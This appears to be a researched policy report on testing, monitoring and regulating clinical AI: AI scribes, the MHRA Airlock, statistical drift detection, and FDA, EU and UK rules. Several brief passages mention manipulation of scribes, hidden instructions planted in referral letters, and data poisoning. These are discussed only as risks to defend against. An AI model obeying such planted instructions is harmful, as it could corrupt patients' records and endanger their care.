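Errors in AI-written records have already affected patients. Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, cites a 2025 press report that an AI tool produced a set of false diagnoses for one patient, who was then mistakenly invited to diabetes screening. That error was fairly easy to discover because the patient got a letter that made no sense, but a patient whose summary omits a symptom gets no such clue.

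The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety in England, is now examining the use of AI scribes in hospitals. Bird & Bird's *AI Scribes in the NHS* (2026) says the investigation was announced on 6 August 2026. According to HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, hospitals are adopting the tools faster than their risks are being established, and the systems for reporting AI incidents may not be developed enough to reveal problems. HSSIB will look at how scribes have harmed or could harm patients, and who is accountable. It expects to report in summer 2027, so many hospitals will have to choose a scribe before then.

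Participants in a public dialogue wanted to know when an AI scribe was in use and to be able to opt out, particularly in sensitive consultations, according to Digital Health's *NHS AI scribe rollout should include national oversight, report finds* (2026).

### Products that drift beyond their purpose

An AI scribe can start doing the work of a medical device without any decision by its maker. The AI Airlock, an MHRA programme that examines how device rules apply to real products, found evidence of this. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers seven products, chosen from 51 applications, from April 2025 to March 2026. They were the TORTUS scribe, Numan's health coach, an NHS tool that summarises hospital stays, and four diagnostic products for skin, eyes and pathology slides. The programme tested three of the seven in more than one environment and explored the other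 four only by simulation.

Without active guardrails (software that restricts what a model can write), about 39% of real TORTUS notes showed some sign of content outside the product's purpose, compared with 20% with guardrails. These notes were not necessarily dangerous, since a note can go beyond the product's purpose by making a sensible suggestion. But 20% is a lot for a product whose legal status depends on staying within that purpose.

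TORTUS had two guardrails. The Shell removed invented content and worked well in both virtual tests and real use. The other guardrail blocked attempts to manipulate the scribe. It greatly reduced drift in virtual tests but had no significant effect in clinics, where nobody was trying to manipulate the scribe. The fall from 39% to 20% therefore probably came from the Shell. A hospital that had seen only the virtual results might have paid for the wrong guardrail.

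Participants in a workshop were comfortable with Numan's product giving general advice about diet and exercise, but began to see it as a medical device when it combined clinician-reviewed blood results, a memory of the patient's history and advice tailored to a condition. The maker could have added each of these features in a separate update that looked harmless. Hospitals should therefore review each new feature and, at regular intervals, everything the product can do.

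### What to monitor after launch

The Norwegian Directorate of Health advises hospitals to monitor the data going into a system, test new versions on a fixed set of cases and record where predictions differ from what happened to patients. Some of these signals arrive much sooner than others:

| Signal | Available | What it can reveal | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or late inputs | Within minutes | A broken connection | Planned maintenance |
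| Share of patients flagged | Daily | A change in patients or data | A real outbreak |
| Staff responses and edits | Weekly | Lost trust, or careless review | The output has improved |
| Results on a fixed test set | At each update | A change in the model | A change in the test software |
| Confirmed diagnoses | After weeks or years | A loss of accuracy | Treatment prompted by the alerts |

Figures for recent months are misleading when outcomes are confirmed late. If reviewers take up to 90 days to confirm some diagnoses, last month's figures contain only the cases that were quick to confirm, which are often the obvious ones. The hospital can avoid this by comparing each month's figures as they stood after 90 days. In breast screening, interval cancers may appear two years later, so the hospital has to rely on the earlier signals in the meantime.

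Alerts that change outcomes are harder to evaluate, because a correct warning can look like a false alarm once staff have prevented the cardiac arrest it predicted. Reviewers can reduce this problem by judging whether the patient was deteriorating when the alert arrived, instead of counting only arrests. A more reliable method is to hide the alert for a small, randomly chosen group of patients. This is easier to justify for an alert with no proven benefit than for one that has improved care in a trial.

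Missed cases also take effort to find. In the first section's example, the system did not flag 830 patients, of whom 20 had the condition. A reviewer who read 100 of their records at random could expect to find two or three missed cases. A quicker search starts with unflagged patients who later went to intensive care or had the diagnosis in their discharge letter, but it will overlook milder cases.

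### Control limits

A control limit separates ordinary variation from a change that someone should investigate. The hospital measures the usual rate over a stable period, such as a silent trial. For a rate p among n patients, the limits are usually

p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If an alert normally flags 10% of 1,000 admissions a month, the limits are about 7.2% and 12.8%. A monthly rate of 12% could easily be due to chance, but the hospital needs to explain a rate of 14%, even if the cause turns out to be influenza.

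If nothing has changed, a result will fall outside these limits by chance about once in 370 months. Replacing the 3 with a 2 would reveal smaller changes but give a false alarm about once in 22 months. A hospital that tracked 20 measures every week with the narrower limits would have a false alarm almost every week, and staff would probably stop investigating alarms.

### How long a fall in sensitivity takes to detect

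Changes in sensitivity take longer to detect, because only patients who have the condition count. Suppose that a system's sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 70%. The hospital wants a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one, the number of confirmed cases it needs is

n = (1.645 × √(p₀ × (1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁)))² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

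The 1.645 corresponds to the 5% risk in a one-sided test, which looks only for a fall, and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. The answer is about 109 cases, which take almost five and a half months to collect at 20 a month, plus the time to confirm the last diagnoses.

| Sensitivity falls from 80% to | Confirmed cases needed | Time at 20 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | About 420 | 21 months |
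| 70% | About 109 | Over 5 months |
| 60% | About 29 | 6 weeks |

Among 109 patients with the condition, the system would normally miss about 22. If its sensitivity fell to 70%, it would miss about 33, so 11 more patients would go unflagged before the hospital had enough evidence of the fall. Even then, the test would have a one-in-five chance of failing to detect it.

A running total called a CUSUM (cumulative sum) works better than a separate test each month. Monthly tests at the 5% level would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). To detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%, the hospital adds 0.41 to the total for each missed case and subtracts 0.13 for each detected case, but never lets the total go below zero. The total tends to stay low at a sensitivity of 80% and to climb at 70%, and the hospital investigates when it passes a limit set by simulation.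 A large fall in sensitivity pushes the total up quickly, so the hospital doesn't have to wait for the 109th case.

### Thresholds that matter and can be measured

A statistically clear change can be clinically trivial. If a scribe writes 100,000 notes a month, an increase in its error rate from 1.0% to 1.1% is just outside the control limits. Whether the 100 extra faulty notes matter depends on how serious the errors are. MHRA concluded from the Airlock that makers should choose thresholds that are clinically meaningful as well as statistically detectable.

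The opposite problem is common in small groups. Eye2Gene, one of the Airlock products, helps diagnose inherited eye diseases. These are so rare, and sometimes so hard to confirm genetically, that a serious fall in accuracy could go unnoticed. DeepX, a skin-cancer tool, may work worse on skin tones that are uncommon in British data. If only 2 of a hospital's 20 monthly cases come from such a group, the hospital needs four and a half years to collect 109 cases from it.

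Octopath, which reads pathology slides, had a sensitivity of about 91% that varied noticeably from week to week. The Airlock report attributes the variation to a shift in patients, but chance could produce much of it if there were few positive cases each week. With 30 positive cases a week and a true sensitivity of 91%, the measured sensitivity would often fall anywhere from about 80% to 100%.

A hospital should therefore first decide how large a drop in performance would make it change or stop the system, then calculate whether it has enough cases to detect a drop of that size. If it has too few, it can pool data with other hospitals, inspect individual errors or keep a second clinician's check in place.

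### Scrutiny that weakens with familiarity

The hospital must also monitor the people who check the output. In real use, TORTUS had a precision of 0.989, which normally means that about 99% of what a tool wrote was correct, though precision does not count omissions. Workshop delegates expected users to check such a reliable tool less carefully over time. They did not measure this, but it fits the experiments on automation bias described earlier.

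The effect on patients could be large. If a scribe makes 100 serious errors a month and doctors correct 90 of them, 10 remain in the records. If the doctors later correct only 70, 30 remain, even though the scribe makes no more errors than before.

Airlock participants considered using review time and the number of edits as signs of how carefully clinicians were checking notes. Both are ambiguous, because clinicians also make fewer edits when a scribe improves. A hospital can distinguish a better scribe from less careful checking by having someone compare a random sample of signed notes with the recordings. If edits fall and the signed notes contain more errors than before, clinicians are checking less well.

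### Planned changes and changed models

A predetermined change control plan lets a maker agree some future updates in advance with whoever approves the device, so that each one doesn't need a new assessment. The plan lists the permitted changes, the tests for each, the results that count as a pass, and how to return to the old version. The plan for the NHS summarising tool in the Airlock covered changes to its prompts, reference data and underlying language model. Its makers continuously monitored the tool for invented content and completeness, and an update could go ahead only if it met set standards on both.

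Such plans had no formal legal basis in Britain during the Airlock's second phase. Draft regulations from 2026 would provide one, but only for products that need assessment by an approved body (an independent organisation that certifies devices). The draft doesn't cover Class I devices, and a scribe that isn't a device has no regulator to approve a plan.

The type of change is a poor guide to its importance. DeepX explored whether a plan could allow clinicians, in stages, to confirm fewer of its results. The model would stay the same, but mistakes that clinicians used to catch could reach patients. The NHS tool's team found that replacing the language model could be a minor or major change, depending on whether the new model came from the same family and reasoned in the same way.

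A supplier that rents its language model from another company may not control when the model changes. Airlock participants said such changes can be hard to divide into distinct updates. Even if the maker has an approved plan, its tests may not include any consultations from the hospital's own clinics.

The NHS England letter says trusts should have contractual rights to monitor performance and manage changes, including "at AI model update milestones". A hospital can use those rights to test a new model before it goes live. Suppose it runs the old and new models on the same 500 recorded consultations, with the patients' permission. In 480, the models do equally well. In 14, the new model makes a serious error that the old one avoided, and in 6 the reverse happens. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this bad for the new one about 6% of the time. On its own,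 that is weak evidence that the new model is worse, so clinicians should read the notes from all 20 consultations. If the 14 errors include several missing allergies, the hospital has good reason to refuse the update until the supplier fixes them.

### Shared testing laboratories

If fewer than half of independent hospitals test most of their models, as the survey results suggest, asking each of them to do more may achieve little. A shared laboratory could employ the statisticians and security specialists that a small hospital can't afford, and collect enough patients from rare groups to test a model on them. It could also be independent of the model's maker.

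Pooling cases across hospitals also helps with monitoring. Five hospitals with 20 confirmed cases a month each would reach 109 cases in just over a month. This works if the cause of a problem affects all five, as a faulty update would. If only one hospital is affected, for example because its laboratory has changed its units, data from the other four will dilute the evidence.

The main objection to central testing is that it can't show whether a system will work at a particular hospital. The MHRA notes that a national set of test cases may not replace validation where the system will be used. A laboratory can measure a sepsis model's AUROC on thousands of patients without discovering that one hospital sends the model no temperature readings. Passing the central test could even do harm if hospitals took it as a reason to skip their own checks.

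MHRA warns that shared test sets can also become outdated or unrepresentative, and that makers may fit their products to them if they use the same data for development. Keeping the cases secret and replacing them regularly would help, but someone has to pay for this and decide who gets access. A laboratory that depends on makers' fees has a reason to keep the makers happy, and high fees could exclude small companies. When a model is updated frequently, a certificate for a version from months ago is weak evidence about the current one.

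These objections are strongest against a shared laboratory that replaces local testing. It would be better for the laboratory to run the tests that are the same everywhere, such as those for hidden instructions, corrupted inputs and performance in rare groups, while hospitals check data mapping, thresholds and workflow. The laboratory could help with some of these local checks too. In pathology, external quality assessment schemes send the same samples to many laboratories and compare the results. The shared laboratory could similarly send each hospital a set of invented patients to run through a test copy of its records system. If most hospitals return the expected scores and one doesn't, that hospital's staff know to look for a fault in their own installation.

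## What do regulators require, and how much must be proved before use?

As of late 2026, regulators in the United States, the European Union and Britain let many clinical AI systems reach patients without a controlled trial. What a maker must prove depends on the product's intended purpose and risk and, in the United States, on whether a similar product is already on sale. American and British regulators are considering whether to accept less evidence before launch in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards.

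### American routes to market

A maker whose product resembles one already legally on sale usually applies to the FDA for 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the device statute. It must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one, called the predicate. Both must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. If a low-risk or moderate-risk product has no predicate, the maker can file a De Novo request. The FDA judges the device on evidence about the device itself and, if it grants the request, creates a category that later products can cite. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must show, usually with clinical studies, that the device itself is safe and effective. Most AI devices have used the 510(k) route.

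Suppose a company wants to sell software that marks collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and a similar product already has clearance. The company runs its software on several hundred stored images and finds that it matches the older product's sensitivity and specificity. That is good evidence that the two programs read those images about equally well, but not that either program helps patients or that radiologists respond sensibly to the marks. The FDA can ask for clinical data in a 510(k) submission, but it doesn't always.

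Small losses can also add up over a series of clearances. If each product may be 2 percentage points less sensitive than its predicate, the fifth successor could be 10 points less sensitive than the original. Reviewers can prevent this by looking at a product's own performance as well as its comparison with the predicate.

### Software that escapes review

As the first section described, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. To qualify for this exclusion, the software must also work with medical information and must not analyse images or signals, so image-reading software is always a device.

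The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options was a device. The FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a tool could name one antibiotic when clinical guidelines support only one. Software no longer has to list inappropriate alternatives to avoid enforcement, but the maker is the first to decide whether only one option is appropriate.

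According to MedTech Dive, the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI, which writes text or creates images. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told the publication that most generative tools on sale are used in areas that don't trigger device rules, such as administrative work. In 2024, the glucose-sensor company Dexcom added a generative feature that gives users wellness advice, and said it did not need to apply to the FDA. General-purpose chatbots are also outside the agency's oversight, although many people ask them about their health.

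In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance for AI that is a device, covering what an application should contain and how a maker should manage the product over its life. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the guidance was still a draft on 2 October 2026, and that finalising it and drafting guidance on generative AI are among the agency's top priorities for the following 12 months. Even the final guidance would be a recommendation, so a maker could meet the law in another way. However, section 524B of the device statute already makes security evidence a legal requirement.

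### European and British rules

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software whose output informs diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa, and it moves up to Class IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. For all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must examine the maker's evidence. A companion regulation for diagnostics covers software used with laboratory tests.

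The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI devices that a notified body must assess. Article 9 requires makers to manage risk throughout the product's life. They have to test the system against measures and thresholds set beforehand, and consider whether it could harm children or other vulnerable groups. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cyber-security. Makers have to state the accuracy in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, protect the system against data poisoning and inputs designed to mislead it. Neither article sets a minimum sensitivity, so what counts as "appropriate" will depend on technical standards and on the people who assess the product.

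These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. Systems already on sale by then will generally come under the duties only if their design changes significantly.

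Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act might never apply directly to many medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the device regulations that would also move medical devices to a different part of the Act's annex. The Commission would then have to take the two articles' requirements into account when it wrote detailed rules under device law. Supporters want to spare makers two overlapping sets of duties. But device law covers threats such as data poisoning in much less detail, so protection against them would depend on rules that do not exist yet. The proposal has no effect unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

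In Great Britain, makers of higher-risk devices need an approved body's certificate, but makers of Class I devices register their products themselves. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that makers have placed many AI products in Class I themselves, which leaves regulators with little understanding of the products' risks and benefits. Britain's classification rules are older than the EU's, so a risk alert that would need outside assessment in the EU may need only registration in Great Britain.

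| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual check before sale | FDA compares the device with one already on sale | Notified body examines the maker's evidence | Approved body, or none for Class I |
| Rules specific to AI | Draft guidance from January 2025 | AI Act duties from August 2028, unless the device-law revision removes them | Draft guidance on managing changes, promised by December 2026 |
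| Common products that escape | Some decision support for clinicians | Software with no medical purpose | Note-writing tools that only transcribe or summarise |

National regulators are also trying to agree on common expectations through IMDRF. Its April 2026 draft on the life cycle of AI devices (N93) covers a product from planning and data collection to monitoring and withdrawal. IMDRF cannot make law, so a final version would bind manufacturers only where a national regulator adopted it.

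### What approved devices had been tested on

Authorised AI devices have often had little public evidence behind them. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, Wu and colleagues (2021) examined the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA authorised between January 2015 and December 2020. For 126 devices, the summaries described only retrospective studies. None of the 54 devices the researchers considered high-risk had a prospective study. The summaries for 93 devices did not report testing at more than one site. Only 71 summaries gave the number of cases, and the median was 300.

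Even with no serious errors, 300 cases would support only a claim of fewer than 1 error in 100, and would be far too few to measure performance in small groups of patients. However, the summaries are short and leave out much of what the FDA sees. If a summary doesn't give the number of sites, the gap may be in the summary rather than the testing, but doctors and hospitals can't tell which.

In *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) looked for published clinical validation of 521 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2022. They found none for 226 of them, or 43%. Only 22 had been tested in a randomised trial.

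In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Patel and colleagues linked 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024 to the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices, about 6%, accounted for 182 recall events. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalls were more common among devices without clinical validation.

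The share of early recalls may exaggerate how quickly problems appear, because many of the 950 devices were too new to have had a late recall. The 6% could also be too low, because a company recalls a product only after someone notices a fault, and software that misses a few extra cancers may never be recalled. The link with validation is only a correlation, and devices that skip clinical testing may differ in other ways.

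### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper on how it might regulate these devices. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. It describes itself as a way to gather early views and leaves open whether the agency already has the legal power to do what it discusses. The FDA took comments on 26 questions until 19 October.

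The paper begins with risk. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that one axis is what the software does and the other is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The first axis has four levels:

- **Non-directive:** the software gives information, such as an explanation of what a cholesterol test measures.
- **Action-directing:** it tells someone what to do, such as to go to an emergency department.
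- **Action-taking with supervision:** it prepares a prescription, for example, and a clinician oversees it.
- **Fully autonomous:** it changes a patient's insulin dose by itself.

Lenz compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the risk standard from the first section. Less oversight makes a wrong output more likely to reach the patient. But automation bias can weaken supervision, so a supervised agent could be nearly as risky as an autonomous one.

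The FDA's second idea is to assess competency, drawing on how doctors train and qualify. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that the range of possible inputs and outputs "may be too large" for traditional testing. A chatbot can receive any sentence a patient might write, so nobody can test a representative sample of its inputs the way they could with software that reads 48 blood measurements.

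The maker would start the assessment with benchmarking, using reusable tests to check the device's clinical knowledge, analytic ability, safety behaviour and handling of new cases. Clinical confirmation would come next, because benchmarks can miss problems with users, workflow or the mix of patients. The maker could run the device on past patients' data, conduct a silent trial, have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge the output or carry out a prospective study. These methods are not equally demanding. Clinicians can judge whether a written answer is sensible, but only a study with real users can show whether patients understand and act on it.

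The FDA would evaluate the finished device, as configured for users, rather than the language model inside it. This is the right thing to test, because the Australian benchmark showed that the same models made far fewer mistakes when given the relevant rule. But device makers often know little about a model they rent. The FDA therefore suggests that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential information in a "master file". According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing one would not authorise the model for any use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

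Lenz argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for the verification and validation that device makers already do. More importantly, she points out that a maker has to set its pass marks before testing, and the paper doesn't explain how to do this for a device whose answers vary. To use "responds safely to chest pain" as a pass mark, the maker must first decide what a safe response has to contain and how often the device may fail to give one.

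The most important question in the paper is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before launch in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. That monitoring could include repeating benchmarks, having clinicians review a sample of outputs and checking for a decline in performance. Suppose a maker tests 300 cases before launch instead of 3,000 and finds no serious errors. The system's next 2,700 cases will then be real patients instead of tests. Finding no errors in 300 cases cannot rule out a true error rate of just under 1 in 100, and at that rate a serious error would affect about 27 of those patients.

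The FDA has suggested a similar exchange before. Lenz notes that its guidance on weighing benefits and risks already allows data collected after launch to resolve some doubts about effectiveness, but in her experience the device centre has been reluctant to accept such data. The agency is also testing something close to staged access in its TEMPO pilot, which exempts companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent, according to MedTech Dive.

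### The British National Commission

In September 2025 the MHRA set up an independent commission on regulating AI in healthcare. It published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* groups them into three areas: regulation throughout a product's life (1 to 23), responsibilities shared across the health system (24 to 34), and trust and transparency (35 to 44).

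HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of the 761 respondents to the call for evidence disagreed that the current rules were sufficient to ensure safety and performance. Yet techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted* reports that two-thirds of the industry respondents said the rules restricted innovation. Both complaints could be justified, because a maker of Class I software can register it without outside review, while a company that wants to improve a certified device may have to wait for a new assessment. The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages don't represent clinicians or companies in general.

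The best-known recommendation is staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. A new system would first be used under close supervision and tight restrictions. If it proved safe, the regulator would authorise it more fully. HTN adds that the first stage could take place at healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI, with extra risk controls and evidence collected for full authorisation.

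Suppose a maker wants to sell an AI agent that phones patients after surgery. In the first stage, five hospitals might use it only after hip operations, with a nurse listening to every call. If the agent stayed within its limits on missed emergencies, nurses could listen to a sample of calls and more hospitals could join. Full authorisation would come later. The Commission's proposal leaves the most difficult details to the MHRA, including how many patients each stage needs and which results would return a product to the previous stage.

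The Commission recommended clearer cyber-security expectations and guidance covering the whole life of a product. Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that the Commission treated security as a core part of safety instead of a separate technical matter. This fits the evidence from the London laboratory attack, in which a security failure delayed care. However, the recommendation does not specify which tests a maker should run.

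The Commission also wanted continuous monitoring in real use, a way for the public to search for safety information on particular devices, and stronger enforcement powers, including fines. It said contracts should state which risk controls the maker and the hospital are each responsible for. Mills & Reeve describes the Commission's concern about "liability sinks", where a clinician takes the blame for an error that the software or the hospital's use of it helped cause. The Commission made no specific proposal to change liability law.

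The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), but this did not change the law. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that the MHRA has committed to exploring, but not introducing, staged authorisation. The agency plans to consult on new classification rules and publish a full timetable by spring 2027. Guidance on cyber-security should progress during 2027.

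The first test of the timetable is whether the MHRA publishes draft guidance on predetermined change control plans by December 2026, as it promised. The draft was still pending when Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) appeared on 23 November. Until the MHRA publishes it, British manufacturers won't know which language model updates they could agree in advance.

### The case for firm proof before use

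Supporters of requiring firm proof before use can point to systems that looked good until someone tested them properly. If the Toronto hospital had put its kidney-scan model into use without a silent trial, planning to learn from experience, doctors would have had a system that flagged every kidney.

After launch, it is also harder to find out whether a system works. Once most hospitals use it, few remain for comparison. The maker has less reason to pay for a trial that could only damage its sales, and a hospital may have cut staff on the assumption that the system works.

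The MASAI trial shows that a large trial of clinical AI is possible. But a small company could not afford one on that scale, and a language model might be obsolete before the trial had recruited its patients. Someone who wants firm proof before use could accept smaller trials for lower-risk products, and use silent trials to check that a new version behaves like the one originally tested. That check works better for a breast-screening score, where researchers can compare two sets of numbers, than for a chatbot, where every reply may change.

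Health Foundation workshops with 78 members of the British public lend this position some support. Participants' top priority for regulation was accuracy, and they considered human oversight essential. But they were not choosing between waiting for an accurate product and using one sooner whose accuracy was uncertain, and a patient with no other treatment might prefer the second.

### The case for staged access

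The reason for staged access is that some failures, such as nurses muting an alert, appear only when people use a system. If some patients have to be the first, it is safer to start with a few and monitor how the system is used.

Professional bodies in Britain broadly support this approach. Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, particularly welcomed the Commission's support for monitoring, which he said would give doctors confidence to use AI while protecting patients. Neil Lawrence, who chaired the Commission's technology group, argued that generative AI can change once it is in use, so a single approval isn't enough.

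The main weakness is that the first hospitals will be unusual. If the regulator chooses sites that are ready for AI, they will have data scientists, reliable records and time to supervise. A successful first stage in five teaching hospitals would therefore be weak evidence of how the AI would perform in an understaffed hospital, so the later stages should include understaffed hospitals before full authorisation.

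Staged approval can also become a formality. By the end of the first stage, the maker has customers, doctors are used to the product, and the regulator has announced a success, so withdrawing the product is more awkward than refusing it at the start. The regulator can reduce this pressure by publishing the stopping rules in advance and making permission expire unless the maker supplies the evidence, so that nobody has to decide to withdraw a product whose data never arrived.

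### The case for a licence like a doctor's

Medical schools teach doctors broadly, examiners test a sample of their knowledge rather than every disease, senior colleagues supervise their first years of practice, and a regulator can take away their licence. Supporters of this approach say language models need it too, because they also have broad abilities and face questions nobody predicted. Eglovitch reports that the FDA paper cites two recent studies that reached this conclusion. The studies proposed examinations, supervised practice, regular re-evaluation and public reporting.

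The comparison with clinical licensing is most useful for the stages after the exam. A good exam result does not qualify a student to prescribe alone, yet companies often advertise AI models by their scores on exam questions. Licensing AI in the same way would require supervised practice.

But an exam lets examiners infer more about a person than about a language model. People who can work out a difficult diagnosis can nearly always also notice that a patient is confused, or that two pages of the notes concern different people, so examiners can take these abilities for granted. A model may answer a specialist's question correctly and then follow a hidden instruction in a referral letter, which no doctor would do. In the Oxford study, too, models that did well alone were little help to the public.

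A flaw in a widely used model can also affect every hospital on the same day, whereas a weak doctor harms only their own patients. An old exam result is still some evidence of a doctor's competence because a doctor's knowledge changes slowly, but a supplier can replace a model overnight with one that has not been through the same tests.

In its comment to the FDA, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers, model developers and healthcare systems, objected to the word "competency". It asked for tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information from a patient or recognising when to refer someone, to avoid implying that software has general, human-like competence. This suits its members, who could seek authorisation for one task without showing broad ability. It is also sound advice on safety, because an overall score can hide a dangerous weakness in one task.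 However, testing tasks separately may miss problems in how they interact. A chatbot might recognise an emergency in a direct question but miss it in the middle of a conversation about insurance.

### The case for lighter review

Delaying the approval of a good product also harms patients. Clinicians in Nairobi made 16% fewer diagnostic errors with AI Consult, so similar clinics without such a tool make errors every month that it could have prevented. This harm is harder to see than harm caused by a chatbot, because nobody can identify the patients whose doctors would have caught a mistake with software that was still under review.

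The Chamber warned the FDA that a framework that was too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools or discourage investment. It supported the two risk axes but did not want a product's place on them to decide its legal class or route to market. It objected to sudden jumps in requirements, because makers might then design products to stay just under a boundary instead of making them safer. It also pointed out that a tool that sends too many people to hospital causes harm too, and that a regulator that penalises only missed emergencies will encourage this.

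In Britain, techUK, which represents technology companies, asked for a fast route for low-risk tools and a full route for riskier ones. It is hard to decide which tools are low-risk before anyone has tested them. A tool that writes summaries, for example, can look administrative even though it could harm a patient by leaving out an allergy.

Whether earlier access saves or costs lives depends on how many products are good and how quickly someone removes the bad ones. Suppose ten products are ready, and another year of testing would reliably separate the good from the bad. Each good product would prevent 20 serious harms in that year and each bad one would cause 60:

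| Good products out of ten | Harms prevented | Harms caused if bad products stay all year | Harms caused if monitoring removes them in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 160 | 120 | 30 |
| 6 | 120 | 240 | 60 |
| 4 | 80 | 360 | 90 |

If six of the products are good, early release does more harm than good when the bad ones stay in use, but more good than harm when monitoring removes them within three months. If only four are good, even that monitoring is not quite enough to make early release beneficial. People who want lighter review tend to assume that most products are good, while people who want firm proof tend to assume that bad ones will stay in use. Published studies don't give reliable figures for how many products are good or how long bad ones stay in use.

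### The comments on the FDA's paper

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice. In one of them, the Chamber agreed with the FDA that a disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an instruction less directive, but said makers also need positive criteria and worked examples. Otherwise, two companies could put similar products at different points on the scale. The Chamber also wanted the FDA to show when a silent trial would be enough evidence, and to develop its tests with industry and standards bodies.

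The Chamber also argued that a product isn't riskier just because patients use it. A tool that prepares someone for a future appointment is less risky than one that recommends changing a medicine today. That is true when the appointment takes place and the doctor checks the information. But patients usually have less of the knowledge needed to reject bad advice, as the Oxford study showed.

People outside the industry put more emphasis on what happens after launch. In interviews with MedTech Dive, separate from the comments to the FDA, the medical ethicist Kellie Owens welcomed the focus on monitoring and said current standards were too loose. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wanted more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, even when companies don't market them for health. A stricter standard of proof for medical devices could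 push patients towards consumer chatbots, whose makers don't have to prove anything.

### Whether monitoring catches harm in time

Suppose a maker claims a sensitivity of 80%, but the system detects only 70% of cases in practice. As the previous section calculated, a hospital needs about 109 confirmed cases to have a good chance of noticing. If each hospital sees 20 cases a month and takes a month to confirm a diagnosis, the number of extra missed patients depends heavily on how widely the system is in use and whether hospitals share their data:

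| Where the system is in use | Time to detect the problem | Extra patients missed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Five hospitals that pool their data | About 2 months | About 21 |
| 100 hospitals that pool their data | About 1 month | About 211 |
| 100 hospitals that each check alone | About 6½ months | About 1,290 |

These figures support a small first stage, and shared data at any stage. They also depend on hospitals looking for missed cases and acting as soon as they have an answer, but many American hospitals, especially independent ones, do not monitor most of their predictive models after launch. Even good monitoring is slow to detect rare harms. If a chatbot mishandles one suicidal patient in 50, a clinic that sees three such patients a month will take more than a year, on average, to see the first failure.

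Monitoring works best for harm that is frequent, visible and quick to appear. If a sepsis alert floods a ward with false alarms, staff will complain within days. If an eye-disease model misses a slow condition, clinicians may take years to notice, and patients can't recover the sight they lose in the meantime. Allowing early use and collecting more data later could therefore be reasonable for the sepsis alert but reckless for the eye model.

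### Whether tests predict practice

Much of the disagreement about proof before use is about how well tests predict performance in practice. A regulator could demand good results and approve products with confidence if tests predicted it well, but if they had no predictive value, demanding more of them would delay products without protecting anyone.

The evidence differs by type of system. Careful tests of a risk score that hospitals have adapted to their own patients, such as the second version of Epic's sepsis model, can predict its accuracy fairly well, but not whether nurses will respond to it.

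The Oxford study suggests that tests without real users are a poor guide to how language models that advise the public will perform in use. The FDA recognises this problem and plans to follow benchmarking with clinical confirmation, but the maker might be able to choose the method. Running a chatbot on old messages would have much of the same weakness as the benchmark. A study in which real patients use the chatbot would also test how they interact with it.

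### Who pays

A trial before launch costs the maker money and delays future patients' access to the product. Monitoring moves much of the expense to hospitals, which have to collect outcomes, review outputs and investigate changes. According to Mondaq, the British reforms are likely to increase this burden on the organisations that adopt AI. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to do the work.

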